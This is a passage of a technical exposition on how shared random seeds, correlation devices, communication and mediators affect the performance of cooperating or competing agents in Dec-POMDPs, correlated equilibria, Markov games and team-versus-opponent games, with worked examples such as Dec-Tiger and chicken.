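Adding either message alone does not raise the team's score, but adding both raises it by half a point. A designer who tested the channels one at a time would wrongly conclude that the team had no use for either. A shared coin leaves the score at 1/2, and entanglement does too, although it helps in the CHSH game. No policy that meets the no-signalling condition can score above 1/2, because that would require agent 1's announcement to depend on y.

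### Exact values for the decentralized tiger problem

Dec-Tiger is more realistic because its agents can gather better information by waiting. In the standard version, the team earns 20 if both agents open the treasure's door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, the team earns 9 for the treasure and loses 101 for the tiger. The team loses 2 each round that both agents listen.

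With two steps, a controller has both agents listen once. They hear the tiger on the same side 74.5% of the time, and opening the other door then earns 17.9 on average. Otherwise, the controller has them listen again. Its expected total is −2 + 0.745 × 17.9 − 0.255 × 2, or about 10.8. Separate agents cannot tell whether their sounds matched. If each opened the door away from the sound it heard, they would open different doors 25.5% of the time and lose 12.2 on average in the second step. Their best plan is to listen twice and lose 4. Sharing their observations once would raise their expected total by 14.8.

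| Steps | Separate agents | Free communication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.00 | 10.82 | 14.82 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 13.02 | 7.82 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 22.70 | 17.90 |
| 5 | 7.03 | 26.81 | 19.78 |

All of these values are optimal. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* gives the values for separate agents with three and four steps, and *Dec-POMDPs with delayed communication* reports 26.81 for five steps with free communication. Working backwards from the last step, as in the two-step example, reproduces the 26.81 and gives the free-communication values for fewer steps.

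The separate agents make up for some of the missing information by listening for longer. With three steps, each listens twice and opens a door only if both sounds came from the same side. Both then open the treasure's door 52% of the time, and they open different doors only 3% of the time. With four steps, the best plan is to listen three times and open a door only if all three sounds agree. This earns slightly less than the three-step plan because the extra round of listening lowers the reward by 2, and the agents cannot skip it without a penalty. With five steps, they listen four times and open a door if one side leads by at least two sounds. The difference grows so much after the third step because a controller with four or five steps often has time to open a door, let the problem restart and collect a second treasure.

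Late information is worth much less here than prompt information. If each agent learns the other's observation one step late, Oliehoek and colleagues find that the five-step value drops from 26.81 to 10.68. For longer horizons they computed approximate values:

| Steps | Immediate communication | One-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.29 | 34.59 |
| 15 | 93.59 | 53.16 |

A shorter delay never lowers the optimal value, so the optimal value with delayed messages is an upper bound on what agents can achieve without messages. Oliehoek and Vlassis use this bound in *Q-value Heuristics for Approximate Solutions of Dec-POMDPs* to guide the search for separate policies, and find it consistently tighter than the bound from free communication. For long horizons, Koops (2025) similarly calculates the reward a team could earn if the state were periodically revealed to it. The resulting bounds are close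 to the values of the best separate policies found, so those policies are nearly optimal even where nobody can compute the exact optimum.

Dec-Tiger is an unusually demanding case because mismatched actions are penalized so heavily. Spaan, Oliehoek and Vlassis, in *Multiagent Planning under Uncertainty with Stochastic Communication Delays*, varied the probability that messages arrive in time to be useful rather than one step late. Over 20 steps, the team's expected reward in Dec-Tiger rose substantially with that probability, while in a small grid benchmark it varied by only about 1%. A team can therefore lack a lot of information and lose almost no reward if the missing observations would rarely change what anyone does.

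In the same experiments, planners accepted larger move penalties to get information in time. Two robots had to meet in a corner of a maze, and each move carried a penalty of 0.10 on the clockwise route and 0.15 on the other. When messages were equally reliable everywhere, the robots took the clockwise route. They earned a reward of 5.73 if messages always arrived in time and 2.61 if they never did. When messages arrived late only on the clockwise route, the robots took the other route and earned 5.22.

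### Random signals that carry information

A signal shared by the agents can help if it is correlated with the environment, because it then gives them information about it. In the treasure game, a fair coin leaves the score at 1/2, because agent 2 still has to guess the door. Suppose instead that agent 2 sees a light that points to the treasure's door 80% of the time. Agent 2 can follow the light while agent 1 goes straight to the treasure, and they score 80% of the time.

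Meshram distinguishes the coordinator, who mixes actions without knowing anything about the environment, from a "counsellor", who sees the members' observations and sends everyone a common message. Only the counsellor can lower a team's expected cost. The proof that coins are useless does not apply to the counsellor's messages, because the state of the environment now varies with the signal w. If the team always acted as though its luckiest signal had come up, the treasure might not be where that signal implied.

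This can matter when developers choose a common seed for their agents. Two delivery robots might use the time of day as their seed, but traffic also depends on it. If the robots score better with the clock than without it, they may be using it to predict traffic, in which case replacing it with a random number would remove the gain.

### Agents with limited memory

The proof also has each agent choose an action in advance for every history, which is harmless only if the agent never meets the same history more than once. An agent with little memory may return to the same internal state many times. Choosing in advance would make it repeat the same action each time, while choosing randomly on each visit would let it vary.

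*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two states, two agents and two actions, A and B. If both agents choose A in state 1, they receive a reward of R and move to state 2. If both choose B in state 2, they receive R and return to state 1. Any other choice of actions gives them a reward of −R. The agents cannot observe the state and, at first, have no memory.

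Agents that each choose A or B with equal probability pick the right pair a quarter of the time, so they lose R/2 per step on average. No other independent memoryless policy does better from both starting states. If a shared coin tells them to play AA or BB, they are right half the time and break even. But suppose each agent gets one bit of memory and the process starts in state 1. They can then alternate between AA and BB and earn R at every step, with no randomness at all. With a discount factor β, the long-run values are:

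| Policy | Value | With R = 1 and β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, separate coins | −R / (2(1 − β)) | −5 |
| No memory, one shared coin | 0 | 0 |
| One bit of memory each, no coin | R / (1 − β) | 10 |

The shared coin makes up for part of what the agents forget. Bernstein and colleagues prove this in general. For any finite controllers that use a correlation device, and any given starting state, some larger finite controllers without the device do at least as well. They leave open how much larger the controllers must be.

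The correlation device is a small machine that moves randomly between states, and every agent sees the device's current state. Developers could generate the whole sequence of states in advance and give each agent a copy. Each agent's controller is a finite-state machine that chooses an action and updates its memory based on the device's state and the agent's latest observation.

Since the device has a state of its own, it can supply memory as well as randomness. In the example, a device that switched back and forth between two states would act as a clock, letting memoryless agents alternate correctly and earn R/(1 − β) without randomness. An agent that knows the step number never faces the same situation twice in an episode, even if it remembers nothing else, so the proof that randomness is unnecessary applies to it again. Such a team can still lose reward by forgetting, because the agents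 no longer have observations they once had. Liu and colleagues also relax the memory requirement, but differently. Their agents keep all the information they receive but need not store their own past actions, which an agent with a deterministic plan can work out from what it saw.

Correlation devices are most useful when memory or computing time is scarce. Bernstein et al. (2005), in *Bounded Policy Iteration for Decentralized POMDPs*, found that a device improved the performance of a fixed-memory algorithm. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) optimizes the device's transition probabilities together with fixed-size controllers. Gardiner and colleagues observe that work on these devices has mostly aimed at computational efficiency rather than a wider range of behaviour. A device is less useful for a neural network with a long memory, but a common seed may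 help when developers shorten an agent's memory to save computation.

### Constraints that require mixing

A team with perfect memory can still need a shared coin if it has to satisfy a constraint on average. Suppose the two agents in the door game act once, earn a point if they open the same door, and must each open the left door with probability 1/2, perhaps to spread wear between the doors. They can open the same door every time if they share a coin, but only half the time if they flip separate ones. Without the shared coin they lose half a point on average, and none of that loss comes from missing information, because there is nothing to observe.

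The theorem does not apply because the best part of a mixture may break the rule even when the whole mixture follows it. Always opening the left door earns a full point but does not use both doors equally, as the mixture does. Requiring equal use only across the two agents together, rather than for each agent, does not help. Their probabilities of opening the left door would then be p and 1 − p, so they would meet with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2.

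A team that must satisfy such constraints can find its best mixture by linear programming. Give each deterministic product policy d a weight λ_d, and choose the weights to maximize

Σ_d λ_d V(d)

subject to λ_d ≥ 0, Σ_d λ_d = 1 and the constraints on averages. If there are k constraints and each is linear in the weights, some optimal solution uses at most k + 1 policies. The agents therefore need a common seed with only k + 1 possible values, however complicated their policies are. With no constraints, k is 0 and one deterministic policy is enough, as the theorem says. A single limit on average fuel use, for example, would call for a mixture of at most two plans.

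If the constraint is on how often the agents use each door over many rounds, a shared clock can replace the coin. The agents can open the left door in even rounds and the right door in odd ones, which is predictable but uses both doors equally. They need the coin if each door must have probability 1/2 in every round, given everything that has happened before.

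## Agents with different interests: correlated equilibrium

Shared randomness becomes more valuable when the agents have different rewards. Suppose two trucks from different firms meet at a crossroads, and each can yield or go. If both yield, they sort out an order safely and earn 6 each. If only one yields, it earns 2 and the other earns 7. If both go, they crash and earn nothing. Game theorists call this game chicken, and Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses the same payoffs:

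| | Truck 2 yields | Truck 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Truck 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Truck 1 goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A controller that maximized the total payoff would have both trucks yield. But either firm could then reprogram its truck to go, and earn 7 instead of 6. A joint policy for agents with different interests has to be an equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by departing from it alone.

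### Three kinds of equilibrium

Write uᵢ(a) for agent i's reward from the joint action a, and a₋ᵢ for the other agents' actions. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents follow a product policy π, and no agent would do better by always playing some other action:

Σ_a π(a) [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0, for every agent i and action aᵢ′

A coarse correlated equilibrium satisfies the same inequality, but π can be any joint policy. If a mediator draws a joint action from π and privately recommends to each agent its own part, the inequality means that no agent can gain by deciding to opt out before it hears its recommendation.

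In a correlated equilibrium, an agent has no reason to disobey even after it hears the recommendation aᵢ:

Σ_{a₋ᵢ} π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0, for every agent i and all actions aᵢ and aᵢ′

Adding these inequalities over all recommendations aᵢ gives the coarse inequality, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, because under a product policy an agent learns nothing from its recommendation about what the others will do.

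Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. Suppose the mediator picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability and recommends it to both players. If both obey, every round is a draw. A player that decides in advance to ignore the recommendations and always plays the same action also breaks even on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player that is told to play rock knows that its opponent was told the same, and can win with paper. In games where each player has two actions, such as chicken, the two kinds of equilibrium are the same, because always playing one action differs from obeying only when the mediator recommends the other.

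Aumann's original 1974 definition lets each player receive any private signal, which may be more informative than a recommended action. Aumann explains that the two definitions are equivalent in practice. If an action is best after each of several signals, it is also best for a player that knows only that one of them arrived.

Players can reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Aumann proves that if all players start from the same prior beliefs, and each always picks the best action given what it knows, their actions follow a correlated equilibrium, whatever the source of their information. For example, two trucks might use the time of day or the traffic to coordinate, without anyone designing a device for them.

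### Solving chicken by linear programming

Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one truck always goes and the other always yields, for rewards of 7 and 2. In the third, each truck goes with probability 1/3. If the other truck does this, yielding earns (2/3) × 6 + (1/3) × 2 = 14/3 on average, and going earns (2/3) × 7 = 14/3. Each truck therefore averages about 4.67, and they crash in one encounter out of nine.

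A mediator can prevent the crashes by picking one of the three other outcomes with equal probability and telling each truck only its own action. Each truck then earns an average of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. When a truck is told to yield, its partner is equally likely to yield or go, so it earns an average of 4 by obeying and 3.5 by going. When a truck is told to go, its partner will yield, so it earns 7 by obeying and 6 by yielding. Neither truck can gain by disobeying if the other obeys.

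To find the best correlated equilibrium, let b be the probability that both trucks yield, y₁ that only truck 1 yields, y₂ that only truck 2 yields, and c that they crash. The conditions for obedience are

- b ≤ 2y₁, when truck 1 hears "yield";
- b ≤ 2y₂, when truck 2 hears "yield";
- y₂ ≥ 2c, when truck 1 hears "go";
- y₁ ≥ 2c, when truck 2 hears "go".

The first condition, for example, comes from 6b + 2y₁ ≥ 7b + 0y₁, which compares yielding with going. The trucks' total reward is 12b + 9(y₁ + y₂), or 9 + 3b − 9c. It is highest when c is 0 and b is as large as possible. Adding the first two conditions gives b ≤ y₁ + y₂, so b cannot exceed 1/2. The best mixture therefore has both trucks yield half the time and each truck yield alone a quarter of the time, which earns each truck 5.25.

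At this point the first condition holds with equality. When a truck is told to yield, the probability that its partner will also yield is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, so yielding and going both earn 14/3 in expectation. If the mediator told both trucks to yield any more often, a truck told to yield would do better to go.

The same method works for any finite game because the conditions are linear in the probabilities π(a). The correlated equilibria form a polytope, so linear programming can find the best one for any linear objective, such as total reward. Nash equilibria must also satisfy the product condition, which multiplies unknown probabilities together and makes the problem much harder. With many agents, though, even the linear program becomes very large. Ten agents with ten actions each give only 900 obedience conditions but ten billion unknown probabilities.

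A controller could give each truck 6, so the trucks still lose 0.75 each. They lose it because they cannot be relied on to obey the mediator. Missing information or randomness is not the cause, since the mediator can draw any joint action. Incentives can even make correlation useless. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector earns 6 while its partner gets nothing. Taking turns as the lone defector would earn them 3 each on average. But each player always does better by defecting, whatever the mediator recommends, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect.

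Developers might train the trucks as a team with a single averaged reward. Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, applies this approach to chicken. Yielding is then always best, so both trucks yield. If the firms can later adjust their own trucks, each would switch to going, and the trucks crash if both firms switch at once. Zhang measures the damage by this worst case. If only one firm switches, the total falls from 12 to 9, and the trucks are in a Nash equilibrium.

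### Learners that reach equilibrium through shared history

Agents can reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator by learning from repeated play. Regret measures how much more an agent would have earned by acting differently in the past. After t rounds, agent i's average regret for having played j rather than k is

D(j, k) = (1/t) Σ_{rounds in which i played j} [uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ)]

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, have each agent repeat its last action j or switch to another action k. The probability of switching to k is proportional to the regret D(j, k) if it is positive, and zero otherwise. They prove that if every agent does this, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability one.

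The link between regret and equilibrium is simple arithmetic. Let z(a) be the share of past rounds in which the agents played the joint action a. Grouping identical rounds together gives

D(j, k) = Σ_{a₋ᵢ} z(j, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ)]

This is the left-hand side of the correlated-equilibrium condition with its sign reversed and z in place of π. So z approaches the correlated equilibria exactly when no agent has positive regret in the long run. Many learning algorithms guarantee the weaker condition that no fixed action would have done better over the whole history, so their record of play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria.

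The agents draw their actions independently in each round, but their actions are correlated in the record across rounds because each agent's probabilities depend on a history that all of them have seen. Hart and Mas-Colell call this common history a "natural coordination device". In terms of the earlier sections, the record is a mixture of product policies, with the round number as the shared random value.

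The theorem guarantees less about the agents' behavior at any given moment. The record approaches the set of correlated equilibria but may never settle at one point in it. Unless the record converges to a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomizes, it must keep leaving the set, though by less and less. The result also depends on each agent having some chance of repeating its last action. Without that chance, two agents in the door game from the first section that start at different doors and always switch when the other door looks better would swap places forever without meeting.

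### What the average policies lose

After training, developers may want one policy per agent. An obvious choice is the agent's average policy, which plays each action as often as the agent did during training, but this discards the correlation between agents' actions.

Suppose the trucks learn to take turns, so that truck 1 goes in odd rounds and truck 2 in even ones. They earn 4.5 each on average. Neither has any regret, since a truck that switched in its "go" rounds would earn 6 instead of 7, and one that switched in its "yield" rounds would earn 0 instead of 2. Each truck's average policy is to go half the time. If the trucks each draw independently from these policies, they crash in a quarter of encounters and earn 3.75 each on average. These independent policies aren't an equilibrium, because a truck that always yielded would earn 4.

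| Joint play | Reward each | Each truck yields | Reward with separate draws | Gain from deviating alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 4.50 | 1/2 | 3.75 | 0.25, by always yielding |
| Even mixture of the three outcomes without a crash | 5.00 | 2/3 | 4.67 | None |
| Best correlated equilibrium | 5.25 | 3/4 | 5.06 | 0.19, by always going |

The average policies from the even mixture happen to be the mixed Nash equilibrium. The best correlated equilibrium loses less reward than the others, but under its average policies each truck yields so often that the other would do better by always going.

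A team with one shared reward could avoid the loss by repeating the best round in its history. When agents have different interests, that round may not be an equilibrium. In the best correlated equilibrium, both trucks yield at the same time in half the rounds. Those rounds are the best for the pair, but neither truck would keep yielding if it knew that the other would always yield.

Two-player games in which one agent's gain is the other's loss are an exception. Let v be the most that agent 1 can guarantee itself in such a game. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, agent 1 earns at least as much as its best fixed action would earn against agent 2's average policy, which is at least v. By the same argument for agent 2, agent 1 earns at most v. Agent 1 therefore earns exactly v, and none of its actions can earn more than v against agent 2's average policy. Likewise, no action by agent 2 can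 hold agent 1's average policy below v, so the two average policies form a Nash equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors example, both average policies play each action a third of the time, which is the Nash equilibrium of that game.

### Equilibria in games with many states

In a Markov game, the agents all see the current state, each has its own reward, and their joint action influences the next state. Computing an equilibrium can still be hard even though every agent sees the state, and the difficulty depends on what information the policy may use. A stationary Markov policy uses the same action probabilities whenever the game returns to a state, while a nonstationary one can also vary them with the step number.

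*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that even approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general algorithm, and finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest of them. The result holds with two players and a discount factor of 1/2, for equilibria that must hold from every starting state. For equilibria that need only hold on average over starting states, the paper proves hardness when the required accuracy becomes stricter as the number of states grows, but hardness at a fixed accuracy depends on an unproved conjecture.

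The proof by Daskalakis and colleagues uses games in which only one player acts in each state. That player has nobody to correlate with, so a coarse correlated equilibrium is no easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. The player chooses between two actions, and its probability of choosing the second encodes a number between 0 and 1. The rewards and transitions are set so that, in equilibrium, these numbers must follow the rules of a circuit, such as one number being the sum of two others. Finding an equilibrium therefore means solving the circuit, which is known to be PPAD-hard.

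This left open whether the problem was hard only because these games removed any use for correlation. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that stationary equilibria are still PPAD-hard to compute in a class of games where correlation matters, even with two actions per player. In these games, one player controls all the transitions while both players affect the rewards.

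The same games become tractable if the agents share a seed at the start. Farina and colleagues point out that no-regret learning then efficiently produces a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the seed selects the stationary policy each agent follows for the whole game. Unlike a stationary Markov policy, which draws new actions on every visit to a state, the seed can link what the agents do in one state to what they do in another, or on a later visit to the same state.

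Nonstationary equilibria are generally easier to compute. One can work backwards from the last step, solving each state as a one-shot game and adding the resulting values to the rewards at the step before. Agents that do not know the game have to learn it, and two algorithms do this without the number of samples growing exponentially with the number of agents. Both algorithms need the agents to share a source of randomness when they run.

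In *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021), each agent learns separately from the states it visits and its own actions and rewards. If episodes have H steps, there are S states, and no agent has more than A actions, the agents need about H⁵SA/ε² episodes to come within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium, ignoring logarithmic factors. Coming within ε of a correlated equilibrium takes A times as many. The agents don't need to communicate during training, but they must all receive the same random seed before they run. At each state, they use the seed to select an earlier visit to that state, and each agent acts on the policy it had then. This restores the shared history that averaging the policies would lose. Each agent must store its own past policies, but the method doesn't require listing a probability for every joint action.

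V-learning outputs a policy that depends on more than the current state and step. The algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues produces a nonstationary Markov policy, which depends only on those two. However, their bound on the number of episodes is higher, at about H¹⁰S³A/ε³, and agents that learn separately need common random bits during training as well. Jin and colleagues prove that agents in two-player games with opposed interests can use separate seeds, consistent with the argument above for one-shot games.

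### Replacing the mediator

*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, a 2021 paper on a similar algorithm, describes the common seed as implicitly acting as the "trusted coordinator" in a correlated equilibrium. The comparison holds for the actions, since agents with a common seed can reproduce any mixture of product policies. But a coordinator also keeps each agent's recommendation private, and a seed that every agent holds may not keep it private.

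If truck 1 knows the seed and truck 2's program, it can work out when truck 2 will yield, and go then. Jin and colleagues' definitions of equilibrium do not cover this, because they do not allow a deviating agent to use the seed to predict the others' actions. A common seed is therefore enough if one developer controls all the agents and fixes their policies. It is less reliable when firms can modify their own agents, unless they know too little about one another's policies to use the seed this way.

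A public signal, such as a traffic light, has the same limitation because every agent sees it. Each agent then knows how the others will respond, so the agents must play a Nash equilibrium after every signal. Public signals can therefore produce only mixtures of Nash equilibria. In chicken, no such mixture gives the trucks a higher total than the mixed Nash equilibrium, which gives them 14/3 each. A light that lets each truck go half the time prevents crashes but gives them an average of only 4.5 each.

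A public signal improves on independent randomization in the battle of the sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different places. They earn 2 and 1 at one place, 1 and 2 at the other, and nothing if they miss each other. In the equilibrium where they randomize independently, each earns 2/3 on average. If they let a public coin toss choose the place, each earns 1.5 on average. The result doesn't need to be secret, because neither player would want to go alone to the other place.

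Where secrecy matters, a trusted party could prepare the recommendations before deployment. It could draw 10,000 joint actions from the best correlated equilibrium of chicken and give each truck a numbered list of its own actions. The trucks would earn 5.25 each on average with no contact at run time, as long as they stayed at the same place in their lists and neither firm saw the other's list. But the trusted party must know the game in advance, and in a Markov game it would need recommendations for every state and step that might arise.

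Agents can also try to replace the mediator by talking before they play. Two agents can make a public coin toss by each announcing a random bit at the same time and taking the XOR, which neither can bias alone. But in a plain conversation both agents know every message, so they cannot give each other private recommendations and are again limited to mixtures of Nash equilibria. Larger groups can do more, because some members can exchange messages that others do not see. Four or more players can reproduce any correlated equilibrium of a one-shot game by talking. *Communication, correlation and cheap-talk in games with public information* extends this kind of result to games with many steps, including Markov games. If all players have the same information at each point, three are enough to obtain every payoff that a mediator could support by exchanging messages with them.

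For two players, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin proposed in 2000 to hide the recommendations with cryptography. For the best equilibrium in chicken, the trucks would start from a list of four pairs: (yield, yield) twice, (yield, go) and (go, yield). They would then proceed as follows:

1. Truck 1 shuffles the list, encrypts every entry separately and sends the result to truck 2.
2. Truck 2 picks a pair at random. It disguises truck 1's entry so that truck 1 cannot tell which pair it came from, and adds a secret number to its own entry, both without decrypting them. It sends the pair back.
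3. Truck 1 decrypts its own entry, which is its recommendation. It also decrypts truck 2's entry, which the secret number still hides, and returns it.
4. Truck 2 subtracts the secret number and learns its own recommendation.

Each truck must also prove at every step that it has followed the rules. If neither truck can break the encryption, they can do as well as they would with a mediator.

A cryptographic protocol that replaces the mediator is vulnerable to an agent quitting partway, for example because it dislikes the recommendation it has seen. To deter this, the other agent must threaten a punishment, but the threat may be empty because carrying it out would hurt the punisher too. Hubacek, Nielsen and Rosen (2013), in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, prove that in some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without such empty threats. *Sequential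 Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* gives a variant that avoids them for some correlated equilibria. In Chicken, the threat need not be empty. If truck 1 quits, truck 2 can threaten to go, and if truck 1 believes the threat and yields, going is truck 2's best choice. Truck 1 would then earn 2, less than it expects from obeying either recommendation.

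## Teams facing an opponent: the cost of independent randomization

A team whose members share one reward can also need shared randomness if an opponent adapts to its policy. Suppose the opponent hides a treasure behind one of two doors, and the team earns a point if both agents open that door. Neither agent can see where the treasure is. The opponent knows the team's policy but not the outcomes of its random draws.

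If both agents always open the left door, the opponent hides the treasure on the right and the team earns nothing. If each agent tosses its own coin, both open the treasure's door a quarter of the time, wherever it is. If they share a coin that the opponent cannot see, they both open it half the time. The agents have no observations to pool in this game, so they lose the quarter of a point entirely because they lack shared randomness.

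### Why the averaging argument fails

Let V(π, b) be the team's expected payoff when it follows policy π and the opponent replies with b. The team can only count on the worst case, min_b V(π, b). Without an opponent, a mixture of policies was worth the average of its parts, so one of the parts always did at least as well. With an opponent, a mixture can be worth more than any of its parts:

min_b Σ_w q(w) V(π^w, b) ≥ Σ_w q(w) min_b V(π^w, b)

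The opponent must choose a single reply for all values of the seed w on the left-hand side, but can choose a separate reply for each value on the right-hand side, as if it knew the seed. For example, "always left" and "always right" each guarantee 0, but an even mixture of the two guarantees 1/2.

Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied teams that face an opponent without a shared coin. The team-maxmin value is the most that such a team can guarantee, and the correlated team-maxmin value is the most it can guarantee with a secret shared seed:

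- v_ind = max min_b V(π, b), where π ranges over product policies;
- v_cor = max min_b V(π, b), where π ranges over all distributions over the team's joint actions.

In the treasure game, v_ind is 1/4 and v_cor is 1/2. Von Stengel and Koller proved that the opponent always has a strategy that forms a Nash equilibrium with the team's best product policy, and that no other Nash equilibrium is better for the team. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the existence result to games with infinitely many strategies, under some conditions on the strategies and payoffs.

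Other Nash equilibria can be much worse. If both agents open the left door and the treasure is on the right, the team earns nothing, but neither agent can improve the team's payoff by switching doors alone. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) use a game of this kind in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* to show that the ratio of the team's payoff in the best Nash equilibrium to its payoff in the worst can be infinite.

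The order in which the two sides commit to their strategies also matters. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) shows that the team in this game can guarantee only 1/4 if it commits first, but gets 1/2 if the opponent commits first. Once the opponent has fixed its probabilities, both agents can open the more likely door, which requires no randomness. In two-player zero-sum games, the order makes no difference.

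*The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019) shows that the difference in the game's value between the two orders of commitment equals the sum of what each side loses by lacking shared randomness. A lone opponent has nobody to coordinate with, so the whole difference is the team's loss. This fits a result of Meshram that if the order makes no difference without added randomness, then randomness independent of the environment helps neither side.

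### The matching game

The treasure game is the smallest case of a game in which n players, including the opponent, each pick one of m actions. The team earns a point if all n pick the same action, and nothing otherwise.

With a shared seed, the n − 1 teammates can pick one of the m actions uniformly at random and all play it, which matches the opponent with probability 1/m. They cannot do better, because the probabilities that they all pick action 1, all pick action 2, and so on add up to at most 1. At least one of these probabilities is therefore no more than 1/m, and the opponent can choose the corresponding action.

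Without a shared seed, each teammate can pick uniformly, and they all match the opponent with probability 1/m^(n−1). They cannot guarantee more. Each teammate's m action probabilities add up to 1, so their product is at most (1/m)^m, and the product across all n−1 teammates is at most (1/m)^(m(n−1)). Grouped by action, this same product has m factors, each the probability that all teammates pick that action. The smallest factor is therefore at most 1/m^(n−1), and the opponent can choose the corresponding action.

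| Players, including the opponent | Actions | Shared seed | Separate draws | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/10 | 1/100 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 1/10 | 1/1,000 | 100 |

Basilico and colleagues call the ratio v_cor/v_ind the price of uncorrelation. In this game it is m^(n−2), and they prove that no game with n players, m actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1 has a higher ratio.

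### Turning a shared plan into separate policies

The proof by Basilico and colleagues converts the best correlated plan into a product policy. One teammate plays each action as often as it does in the plan, and every other teammate picks uniformly among the actions the plan ever assigns it. Each joint action in the plan then keeps at least 1/m^(n−2) of its probability, so the team keeps at least that share of its payoff whatever the opponent does.

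A team can lose most of its payoff if each agent keeps its own frequencies from the plan but randomizes independently, though this may seem the more natural approach. Suppose the treasure is worth 1 behind the left door and 99 behind the right. With a shared seed, the agents should both open the right door 1% of the time and the left door otherwise, which earns 0.99 on average wherever the treasure is. If each agent separately opens the right door 1% of the time, they both open it only once in 10,000 attempts. The opponent then hides the treasure behind the right door, and the team earns about 0.01 on average.

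Schulman and Vazirani show that copying the plan's action frequencies gives no guarantee. They propose instead that each of k teammates choose actions with probabilities proportional to the kth roots of those frequencies, which makes rare actions more common. Here, both agents open the right door about 9% of the time.

| How the agents play | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|
| Shared seed | 0.99 |
| Separately, each keeping its own frequencies | 0.01 |
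| Separately, one keeping its frequencies and the other uniform | 0.50 |
| Separately, using square roots of the frequencies | 0.83 |

In this example, the square roots happen to give the best product policy. With this policy, the team loses about a sixth of its payoff by drawing separately, but it would lose 99% with a careless conversion.

Schulman and Vazirani measure the loss as a difference instead of a ratio. For payoffs between 0 and 1, their bound becomes

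v_cor − v_ind ≤ v_cor (1 − 1/m^(n−2))

This describes the same worst case as the bound on the ratio, but a loss can look large by one measure and small by the other. With three players and ten actions, the matching game has a ratio of 10 but a difference of only 0.09, because even a coordinated team rarely wins. With ten teammates and two actions, the team's expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/1,024, a difference of almost 0.5.

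### How much teams usually lose

The matching game is extreme because the team earns nothing unless everyone picks the same action. Basilico and colleagues also generated games with random payoffs, 100 for each combination of number of players and number of actions. The average price of uncorrelation stayed close to 1 even with five players. With three players, it approached about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, although the worst case with 150 actions would be 150. Random payoffs probably understate the problem for teams that have to coordinate closely, since a random game has many good joint actions and no penalty for near misses. In games modelled on price competition between firms, correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

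The loss is also limited when an opponent can only hinder the team. In Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, agents travel across a road network while interceptors add a cost to the roads they choose. Suppose ten separate routes of equal length connect two places, there is one interceptor, and the team pays once for each route it uses, however many agents take it. With a shared seed, all the agents take the same random route. If they pick routes separately and uniformly, they use more routes and pay more. The ratio of the two costs is the expected number of different routes:

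m (1 − (1 − 1/m)^k)

where m is the number of routes and k the number of agents. For ten routes, this is 1.9 with two agents and about 6.5 with ten. The matching game would give 10 and a billion. Picking uniformly is only the best separate policy when the interceptor's added cost is large. When it is small, the agents do better to agree on one route in advance and accept that the interceptor will be waiting there. For any network, Orzech and Rinard prove that the ratio grows at most in proportion to the number of agents or to the smallest number of roads whose removal would disconnect the two places, whichever is smaller.

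### Seeds that only some teammates share

Teammates may share secrets in pairs without having one that they all know. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Dicey Games*, study the matching game with three teammates, two actions and one opponent. The team can guarantee

- 1/8 if the three draw separately;
- 1/4 if only one pair shares a seed;
- about 0.278 if every pair shares a different seed;
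- 1/2 if all three share one.

The third figure is surprising because no agent knows all the seeds. Each seed is a random number between 0 and 1, and each agent knows two of the three. An agent plays heads if both its numbers are above 0.3473, and tails otherwise. All three agents play heads when all three numbers are above the cut-off, which has probability 0.6527³, or about 0.278. All three play tails when at least two of the numbers are below it, which is equally likely. Brice and colleagues prove that no other policy guarantees more.

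They also prove that a team never needs to divide a seed's range into more intervals than the opponent has actions. The hard part is finding the cut-offs, which can be irrational, as they are here.

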